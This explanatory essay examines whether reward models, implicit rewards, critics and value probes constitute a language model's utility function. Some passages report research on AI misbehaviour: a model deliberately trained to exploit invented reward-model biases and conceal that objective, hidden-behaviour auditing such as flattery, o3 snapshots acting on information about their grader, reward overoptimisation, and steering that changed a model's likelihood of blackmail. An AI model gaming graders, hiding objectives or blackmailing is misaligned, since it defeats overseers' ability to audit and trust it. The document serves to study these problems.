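By 2026, developers had replaced learned reward models in only some kinds of training. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes learning from human feedback as one part of the training that follows pretraining. Developers use it mainly for style and hard-to-specify preferences, and most of this work still relies on Bradley–Terry reward models. For tasks with checkable answers, they increasingly use automatic checkers instead. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue that human feedback works for broad qualities such as helpfulness but suits reasoning poorly, because an answer can read well and still contain a logical error.

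A checker's score is easier to interpret than a reward model's. A score of 1 means that the answer passed, whatever the prompt, and the score doesn't blend different judges' opinions. But it doesn't show which of two problems is more important to solve, and a checker works only where there is something definite to check.

AI judges can handle a wider range of tasks, and they cost much less than human ones. Pan and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour their own writing and that their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. If an AI judge only picks the better of two answers, a reward model trained on its choices still won't give scores that can be compared across prompts.

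Developers can also give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. This makes more of the standard explicit, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. A poem and a piece of medical advice that both score 8 out of 10 are equally good outcomes only if the rubric writers designed the two scales to match.

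## What remains of the reward model after training?

Once training ends, developers normally stop using the reward model, whether it learned from human judges, AI judges or a rubric. The assistant that people talk to is the policy, which generates answers without using any score. The reward model therefore fails the causal test for the same reason as a PPO critic: reversing its output would not change those answers. But the policy may retain information about the reward model's scores. If training worked perfectly, one could calculate those scores, apart from a constant for each prompt, from the probabilities of the policy and the model it started from.

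### Which network answers the user

Developers typically start by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, which is trained further, and another stays frozen as the *reference model*, π_ref. Developers also train a reward model on comparisons between answers, and PPO adds a critic. Some developers start the critic as a copy of the reward model because the critic has to predict roughly the same score.

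The reward model's score is only part of the reward. In the standard setup that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, describe, the algorithm adds the score at the last token and subtracts

β ln[π(token) / π_ref(token)]

at every token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives 0.25 costs about 0.07. Over a long answer these costs add up, which discourages the policy from drifting far from what the reference model would write.

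| Network | Role in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes answers and learns from their scores | Answers users |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the penalty | Not needed |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Not needed |
| Critic (in PPO) | Predicts the remaining reward at each token | Not needed |

Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers usually didn't save or release the critic. The reference model survives in a sense, because the policy started from its weights. The reward model influenced the policy only through the scores it gave to answers.

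### Scores that stay in use

Some systems still use the reward model after training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Suppose the policy writes a bad answer 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, and the reward model always scores good answers higher. With n = 4, the user gets a good answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With n = 16, it is about 97%. If someone reversed the scores, the user would get a good answer only when every answer was good, which happens about 0.2% of the time with n = 4.

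So the reward model passes the causal test here. The arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect the system's choices, because the system only compares answers to the same prompt. For the same reason, we can't tell from its choices how it would rank a good poem against good medical advice.

A critic can be used before the answer is finished. Liu and colleagues combined PPO-trained policies with the critics trained alongside them, running a tree search much like AlphaZero's before each token.

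One task was to continue a gloomy opening in a positive tone. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy's most likely next word was "bad", and the sentence stayed negative. The search chose "person" instead, and the sentence ended positively. Compared with sampling from the same policy, the search raised the share of continuations with the right tone by 34 percentage points when the target was positive and 26 when it was negative. For chatbots trained to be helpful and harmless, it raised the win rate in human comparisons by only 5 points. Using the critic just to pick the best of 50 finished continuations had little or no effect on tone.

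These gains contrast with the results for mathematical reasoning, where critics did little better than chance at choosing the next step. Tone is probably easier to predict than whether a line of reasoning will work out, because a single word often determines the tone.

Adding the search gives the combined system a candidate utility function that the policy alone lacks. But the critic's estimates include the remaining penalties for departing from the reference model, and the search considers only the tokens that the policy ranks highest. As with AlphaZero, the system's choices depend on the policy as well as the critic's estimates.

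### What a perfectly trained policy keeps

Most of this pipeline's products have no search, so any trace of the reward model has to be in the policy. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To find the best policy, define

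π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

If we put this expression for r into J, the terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales them.

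We can also use the expression for r to work backwards from a trained policy. The quantity β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is called the *implicit reward*. After perfect training, it equals the original score minus β ln Z, a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The comparisons determined the reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the implicit reward recovers everything they determined.

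Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.8 to a worse answer with reward 0, and probability 0.2 to a better answer with reward 1.

| β | Probability of worse answer | Probability of better answer | Implicit reward of worse answer | Implicit reward of better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.41 | 0.59 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is exactly 1 in both rows, as it should be after perfect training. But with β = 1, the policy still writes the worse answer more often, so someone who saw only the policy would conclude that it favours that answer. The better answer becomes more likely than the worse one only when β is below about 0.72.

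*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this relationship to train a policy without a separate reward model. It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant for each prompt cancels, and adjusts the policy to make its implicit reward fit the judges' comparisons. A developer who uses DPO has no reward model to discard, but anyone who keeps the reference model can still calculate the implicit reward.

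### Any policy is optimal for some reward

The implicit reward comes from the policy and is still there after training, but it is a problematic candidate for the utility function because the formula fits any policy. We can take any two models that give every answer some probability, call one the policy and the other the reference, and define r as β ln(π/π_ref). The policy is then exactly optimal for r. For example, if an error in the training data teaches a model to end its answers with a stray "thanks", the implicit reward will be high for answers that end that way, and the model will maximise it perfectly, subject to the penalty.

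*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the equally general result that a language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". "Soft" refers to the same bonus for variety as in soft actor-critic. The result applies to every language model, including one with random weights. This generality is an advantage for designing a training method, which is how the paper uses it. As an account of a model's goals, however, the result has the same weakness as the bottle cap's behavioural objective.

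The implicit reward also depends on the choice of reference model. In the example with β = 1, the policy gives the worse answer a probability of 0.60 and the better answer 0.40. The implicit reward favours the better answer by 1 when computed with the original reference model, but favours the worse answer by about 0.39 when computed with a reference that gives both answers 0.5. The policy is optimal for both rewards, each with its own reference, so the implicit reward fails the uniqueness test unless there is a reason to prefer one reference.

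The natural reference model for computing the implicit reward is the one from which training started. The implicit reward then measures what training changed, which isn't the same as what the model now prefers. If training makes a very cruel model slightly less cruel, the implicit reward will favour kindness even though the model's answers are still mostly cruel.

A claim about implicit rewards is informative only if it could turn out to be false. Two such claims are that a model's implicit reward matches the score used in training and that it ranks new answers the way human judges would.

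### Does every language model contain a reward function?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, even if it has never been through reinforcement learning. They call this reward model's output the *endogenous reward* and prove that it is equivalent to a reward learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a fixed set of examples of expert behaviour.

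The construction treats the model's logits as Q-values. Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and s′ the text with that token added. Leaving out discounting and setting the weight on variety to 1, we get

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over all possible tokens,

ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′).

Pan and colleagues explain that the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts.

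Combining the last two equations gives r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, the V terms cancel from one token to the next, as they do in reward shaping. If V is 0 after the last token, the total is

ln π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks complete answers by how likely the model is to write them.

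This makes the assumption about experts very important. If 70% of the relevant training text repeats a myth and 30% corrects it, a model that predicts this text perfectly gives the myth a reward 0.85 higher than the correction. The reward fits the text well, but it does not depend on which statement is true.

The rewards for individual tokens are even less definite. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in the text doesn't change any probabilities, so next-token training can't rule out this shift. But the shift lowers the reward of the preceding token by 5 and raises the reward of the next one by 5.

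The theory also needs the bonus for variety to make the model's behaviour optimal. Without it, a model that maximised its own log-probabilities would always write its most likely answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with those log-probabilities as a reward drifted towards predictable, formulaic text, a tendency it calls *triviality bias*. So the original models can't have been maximising their log-probabilities alone, because then this training would have changed little.

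The training still helped on most measures. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on good writing, improved from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long-form writing but fell from 85.8 to 84.7 on a test that included continuing stories. Wang and colleagues then added a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, and reduced the bonus for tokens the model was already nearly certain to write. With this change, the model scored 86.3 and 86.4 on the two tests.

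Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar equivalence for fine-tuning on demonstrations, but they use a different reward, which scores each token by how much higher its log-probability is at the end of fine-tuning than at a halfway checkpoint. In a question about overtime pay, they changed the correct step "5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60" to "5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110", and the wrong digit got a low reward. Training on these rewards consistently improved four language models on instruction-following tests.

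The rewards improve a model, which was not guaranteed, but this doesn't require the model to have been pursuing them already. The difference between two checkpoints shows what the model learned in between. If a model is getting better at arithmetic, the later checkpoint should assign a wrong digit a lower probability than the earlier one did.

Some researchers who treat logits as Q-values accept this limit. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the endogenous reward but note that it mainly measures how likely a text is, not whether its reasoning is sound. They add a signal from sampled solutions that pass a final check.

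Another approach is to fit a separate reward function to a trained model's behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) adds a scoring layer to the base model and trains it to explain the outputs of a model that learned from human feedback. But the loss is especially high when a toxic output scores above a non-toxic one, so the researchers have to supply part of the ranking in advance.

### How far real training falls short

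The formula for π* describes perfect training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how close real models come to it. Its main measure was *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

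A low score doesn't necessarily mean that training failed, as the example with β = 1 shows. So they also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of judges prefer answer w to answer l, the best policy satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = [π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

The table compares this ideal with four open models on a dataset that records how the judges' votes split. The figures for the ideal are medians over a range of β, and the last two columns adjust for answer length.

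| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures exaggerate the problem, because judges usually prefer longer answers, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Even after the adjustment, these models are barely better than chance, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model explains only a small part of the shortfall.

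Chen and colleagues then studied how rankings change during DPO by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. When the model's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already in the right order.

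Wrong rankings are provably hard to reverse with DPO. Let c = ln[π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)], where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, so c measures how strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it falls below −ln σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69. If β = 0.1 and c = 50, which for 200-token answers is a log-probability difference of 0.25 per token, the loss has to fall below 0.007 before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

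These results concern the policy's probabilities, which determine what users see. The implicit reward removes the reference model's contribution, so it can rank a pair correctly when the probabilities don't. As DPO lowers the loss on a pair, it improves the implicit reward's ranking long before it reverses the order of the probabilities. Inferring the model's preferences from its probabilities would therefore give different results on many pairs than inferring them from the implicit reward.

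### When the wording changes

A utility function should give similar values to two answers that mean the same thing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing implicit reward models with ordinary ones. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same preference data with the same loss. The only difference was that ordinary reward models calculated the score with a scoring layer, while implicit ones used β ln(π/π_ref).

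In one experiment, the training data paired replies that agreed with a statement with replies that disagreed, and agreement was always preferred. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these pairs perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training must have reversed the preference for the new wordings.

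Razin and colleagues trace this to how language models distribute probability. Raising the probability of the exact words in a preferred answer makes other words that could appear in the same place less likely, including synonyms. Lowering the probability of the words in a rejected answer can make synonyms of those words more likely. A scoring layer depends less on the exact words, because the network's internal state is often similar for sentences with similar meanings.

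The experiment used only four preferred and four rejected replies, all handwritten, so 2% is an extreme result. The researchers also trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a large dataset of general chat. The ordinary reward models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on new answers of the same kind and on answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The implicit rewards depend more on wording, but they did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

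Implicit rewards may also be weaker because the same model has to write good answers as well as recognise them. To test this, Razin and colleagues used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit rewards picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than the ordinary reward models did, even though the models behind them never produced a valid route.

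A policy's implicit reward can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one even if training has raised the probability of a right answer by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a valid route, the trained model might have a chance of about one in 45 million. Someone who read the implicit reward as a utility function, without allowing for the reference model, would wrongly expect the trained model to write valid routes.

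### When the score rises and quality falls

Training can also transfer a reward model's mistakes to the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

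Chen and colleagues saw a related pattern with DPO. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the *win rate*, how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out comparisons was still improving, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

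Where a reward model and the judges disagree, a heavily optimised policy can follow the reward model. Using the reward model's score as the policy's utility function would then predict its answers to prompts like those in training better than using the judges' preferences. But a policy could also get high scores by learning a few habits that the reward model overrates, such as writing long answers or sounding confident. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a case in which a high score requires something the policy has never practised.

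### A model trained to please reward models

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have and trained a language model on documents describing them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these biases. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and to answers in Spanish that mention a colour.

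Marks and colleagues also trained the model to act on most of the biases, but held a few back, including the one about Spanish. The model acted on those too, although it had only read about them. A better explanation than a separate habit for each bias is that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models like.

After training, Marks and colleagues' model retains something like a reward model, as information inside the policy about what reward models prefer. Inspecting the real reward model wouldn't reveal this information, because the biases it describes were made up. The late o3 snapshots in Højmark and colleagues' experiment also acted on written information about their grader. Marks and colleagues created their model's objective deliberately, so their experiment shows that a language model can have such an objective, but not how often ordinary training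 produces one.

Marks and colleagues then trained the model to hide its objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

Kocher and colleagues later tried a simple automatic method on an open copy of the experiment, which other researchers had made with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the original and trained models on ordinary web text and ranked tokens by how much their logits had risen. Words related to at least a third of the 52 biases appeared near the top, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Several forms of "AI" also ranked very high. Words for colours appeared as well when they used text in Spanish or a mixture of languages.

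At any point in a text, the change in a token's logit differs from ln(π/π_ref) only by an amount that is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by the change in their logits therefore gives the same order as ranking them by implicit reward, with the original model as the reference.

That ranking gives an auditor a list of topics to investigate, but it could easily mislead someone who read it as a list of the model's preferences. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, so such a reader would conclude that the model prefers to talk about Kotlin. But the bias about Kotlin is that reward models supposedly *penalise* a certain feature of the language. The word probably became more likely because the training documents discussed it.

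Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

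The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Marks and colleagues' model had learned its biases partly from documents. An objective learned from rewards alone, without any description of it, could be harder to find.

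## Do language models carry a value estimate of their own?

A finished language model usually has no critic, but its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, may contain a forecast of its own success. Researchers look for this forecast with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Unlike an implicit reward, which comes from a model's output probabilities, the forecast need not affect what the model writes. Finding it therefore doesn't show that it influences behavior. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

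### A forecast in a few neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied open models solving problems with checkable answers. Their probe takes one layer's activations at a given token and outputs V, an estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be correct. They trained it much like the commuter's critic, by shrinking its *temporal-difference errors*, which are the gaps between each estimate and the next, and between the last estimate and the actual reward of 1 or 0. The training adjusts only the probe, not the language model.

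A layer's activations at one token form a list of numbers, and Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe. The probe still worked about as well after they disconnected the lowest-ranked 99%. They call the remaining neurons *value neurons*.

The value neurons' forecast is weak before the model starts writing. Xu and colleagues measured how often a problem the model went on to solve got a higher estimate than one it failed, where guessing would give 50%. Across four models and two sets of problems, the value neurons averaged 67%. Asking the model how confident it was gave 52%, while using only the length of the question gave 62%. For the smallest model, question length beat the value neurons on both sets. Part of the early forecast may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. By the end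 of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 80%.

The researchers also looked for *dopamine neurons*, named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They measured how each paragraph of an answer changed the model's chance of success by having the model continue many times from the end of that paragraph. They trained a second probe to predict the large changes, and it too needed only a small share of the neurons. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake.

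These predictions are noisy but useful, with an average correlation of 0.28 across the layers of one model. Three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when the second probe was used to select one of four candidate next steps, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested did little better than chance at a similar task.

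Forecasts of a model's success don't rank outcomes by how much the model prefers them. A model might have a 99% chance of adding two numbers correctly and a 5% chance of finding a fatal flaw in the design of a bridge. An accurate forecast would be far higher for the sum, but that wouldn't mean the model would rather get the sum right than find the flaw.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and retested the model on MATH500. They repeated this separately for four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average accuracy over the four layers.

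| Which 1% of neurons they removed | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons that a standard pruning method, Wanda, ranks as most important | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In the worst case, removing the value neurons from layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%. The researchers then compared reasoning with factual recall, removing value neurons only from layer 2. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Of two factual recall tests, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

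Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different neurons. The other is that value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, and setting those activations to zero could disrupt the network whatever they represent. In layer 2, they also removed neurons chosen by four methods related to extreme activations or weights, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Unusually large activations are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect in layer 2, but they report no such check for layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

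The contrast between reasoning and recall might also arise because reasoning takes more words. Suppose the damage ruins one token in 200, and one ruined token spoils an answer. Then about 98% of five-token answers would survive, but only about 37% of 200-token answers. General damage to the network could therefore look like specific damage to reasoning. Comparing reasoning with a task that needs long answers but little reasoning, such as copying out a text, would help distinguish the two.

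Even if the neurons encode the forecast and the model needs it, the experiment shows only that the forecast helps the model reason. A chess player who suddenly couldn't tell good positions from bad ones would play badly but still want to win.

The forecast also seems to partly predate reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained probes on the original Qwen model and on the version later trained with rewards. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same in both, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The original model had never been rewarded for solving problems but already had much of the same signal, so the signal is unlikely to mainly reflect what reward training led the model to want.

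### A probe in place of a critic

POISE, Choi and colleagues' method for avoiding training a critic, uses a similar forecast. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, predicts the policy's average reward on a prompt. Its inputs are the policy's activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about each token.

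The researchers compared this probe with a separate critic as large as the policy. They used four models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. When both were trained on the same 4,096 examples, the probe had a smaller average error than the critic in 16 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, and its predictions correlated better with measured success rates in 18. For Qwen3-4B on coding problems, the correlation was 0.61 for the probe and 0.06 for the critic.

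This comparison favours the probe, because it had access to one of the policy's answers while the critic saw only the prompt. Full training runs are a fairer test, since PPO's critic also sees the answer as the policy writes it. After training with POISE, Qwen3-4B scored 50.1 on a set of mathematics competitions, compared with 49.3 after PPO. On 17 broader benchmarks, it scored 58.1 and 57.2, and a second model scored 49.9 and 49.3. The differences are small, so the safest conclusion is that the probe works about as well as a critic of the policy's own size.

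The probe's input is an answer's activations, so using its output as the baseline for that same answer biases the updates. Suppose the policy writes two correct solutions, one confident and one hesitant. Both earn a reward of 1, but the probe outputs 0.9 for the confident solution and 0.5 for the hesitant one. Using these outputs as baselines gives advantages of 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours hesitant writing even though both solutions earned the same reward.

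POISE therefore has the policy write two independent answers to every prompt and computes each answer's baseline from the other's activations. If the confident and hesitant solutions are equally likely, both now have an average baseline of 0.7 and an average advantage of 0.3. When Choi and colleagues instead computed each answer's baseline from its own activations, the mathematics score fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

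In one test, the probe predicted success rates with a correlation of 0.78 when given only the policy's average uncertainty about its tokens, and 0.82 when given the activations from the end of the reasoning. Much of what the probe detects is therefore close to ordinary confidence, which a model can have about a task whether or not it prefers that task to another.

### Values learned within a prompt

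Language models can also learn about rewards from a single prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game. In each round, the model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose left or right again and received some points. They prompted it to collect as many points as possible. Over 30 rounds it often found the best choices, and a Q-learning algorithm described its behaviour better than one based only on immediate points.

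The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference errors of the Q-learning algorithm. Switching off that feature made Llama score significantly worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to the errors did not make it behave less like one. Llama had learned only to predict text, so it evidently acquired this way of tracking rewards without reinforcement learning.

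This is causal evidence that a value-like signal affects choices, but it doesn't show what goals Llama has of its own. The prompt supplied the goal of collecting points, and switching off the feature made Llama worse at pursuing that goal rather than giving it a different one.

A second task gives a stronger reason for caution. Llama was given a record of another agent, a Q-learner, navigating a small grid, and had to predict the Q-learner's next move. Llama's activations again contained features that matched Q-values and temporal-difference errors, but these were the Q-learner's values and errors. Switching off four of the error features made Llama's predictions worse. A value signal inside a language model can therefore describe what an action is worth to someone else, such as a character in a story, and a probe that finds the signal wouldn't necessarily show whose values it represents.

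A network can be good at reaching rewards without containing the kind of value estimate that Demircan and colleagues found. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar grids and mazes, using a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, it often went straight to the goal after seeing a single reward, and it did much better than Q-learning agents that had the same record. Fang and Rajan concluded that it neither learned values from experience nor planned with a model of the maze, which are the two standard approaches. It stored intermediate results alongside its memories of the exploration and retrieved them when it had to act.

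### Steering a model's choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to change which of two tasks the model chose to do. They first showed Google's Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks, let it pick one from each pair, and fitted a utility to each task that best explained the picks. The picks compare different prompts, so they provide a ranking that a reward model lacks, such as whether a poem ranks above medical advice.

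The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. For tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with utilities from a separate round of choices. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, which they call the preference vector. They added this vector to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other.

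At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

Gilg and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that a language model contains something like a utility function that affects its choices. But they found their vector by fitting the model's choices, without using any reward or critic from training, so the result doesn't show that a forecast of reward, such as the one in Xu and colleagues' value neurons, plays this role.

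The same method failed to steer a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted that model's choices better than it predicted Gemma's. In Gemma, several directions at right angles to one another predicted the choices on familiar kinds of tasks, so the researchers don't claim to have found *the* preference vector. They also chose the range of steering strengths in their main graph after seeing the results, partly to keep the model's output coherent.

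The failure with Qwen doesn't prove that Qwen lacks such a signal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that best changed the model's output. A researcher who steers only with the best probe could therefore miss a signal that the model uses.

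The preference vector also depends on the character the model is playing. When Gemma had its usual helpful persona, harmless replies scored higher on the vector than harmful ones. When it was prompted to play an evil character, the order reversed. Adding the vector to the evil character's activations made its answers more evil. If the vector measures utility, it measures the active character's utility, and the same network can have several conflicting utility functions.

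*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that report signals resembling pleasure and displeasure. In one, researchers at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions lay along a single axis, but a simple scale from bad to good can't explain why steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made the model less likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals, while steering towards "desperate" made it more likely.

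Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in a maze where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The difference between the activations for the two outcomes gave an axis that also tracked whether the model answered unrelated questions correctly. Steering towards the penalised end made the model backtrack, refuse requests and report less confidence, and it had the same effects on a copy that had never been trained in the maze. Han and colleagues propose that the axis could reflect how well things are going for the model's goals, but these effects would also fit a signal that the model has made a mistake.

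In the third study, Ren and colleagues inserted transcripts of conversations into models' memory and asked the models which of two conversations had made them happier. A probe predicted the answers almost as well as a utility function fitted to those answers. But the answers were reports about the past, and predicting them doesn't show that the underlying signal leads the model to seek one kind of conversation over another.

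Williams argues that all three signals could be something other than pleasure or displeasure, such as preferences, judgements about value, or beliefs about a character's feelings. Preferences would be enough for a utility function, which doesn't have to feel like anything. The other two explanations remain a problem, because a model can judge that an outcome is bad, or represent a character's distress, without acting to avoid either.

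### The missing test

Xu and colleagues started from a signal that predicts reward and then measured competence, while Gilg and colleagues started from choices and then measured choices. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that connects the two by changing a signal that predicts reward and checking whether the model's preferences between outcomes change while its competence stays the same.

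The test would need two kinds of choice. In the first, the model picks which of two tasks to do, as Gemma did. Raising the signal for one task might make the model pick it, but perhaps only because it now expects to succeed. The second kind therefore has to leave the model's skill out of it. For instance, the model could decide whether a fixed donation goes to a library or a hospital, with someone else making the payment. The researchers would also assign the model tasks directly, to check that it still does them equally well. The possible results would support different conclusions:

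| What the signal is for | Skill at assigned tasks | Choice between tasks | Choice between outcomes that need no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though a probe can read it | Same | Same | Same |
| Keeping track of progress while reasoning | Worse | Same, or erratic | Same |
| Choosing tasks the model expects to do well | Same | Shifts towards the raised option | Same |
| Ranking outcomes | Same | Shifts towards the raised option | Shifts towards the raised option |

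Xu and colleagues' removal experiment fits the second row best, although they didn't offer the model any choices. Gilg and colleagues' result fits either of the last two rows, if Gemma was as competent under steering as without it.

A shift in the last column would still need controls. Random directions of the same size should have no effect, and lowering the signal should push choices the other way. The researchers should also try several directions for the same signal, since the best direction for probing may not be the best for steering. They should repeat the test with different characters and instructions. If the same signal favours the hospital under one prompt and the library under another, a developer would need to know which character the model was playing before using the signal to predict its choices.
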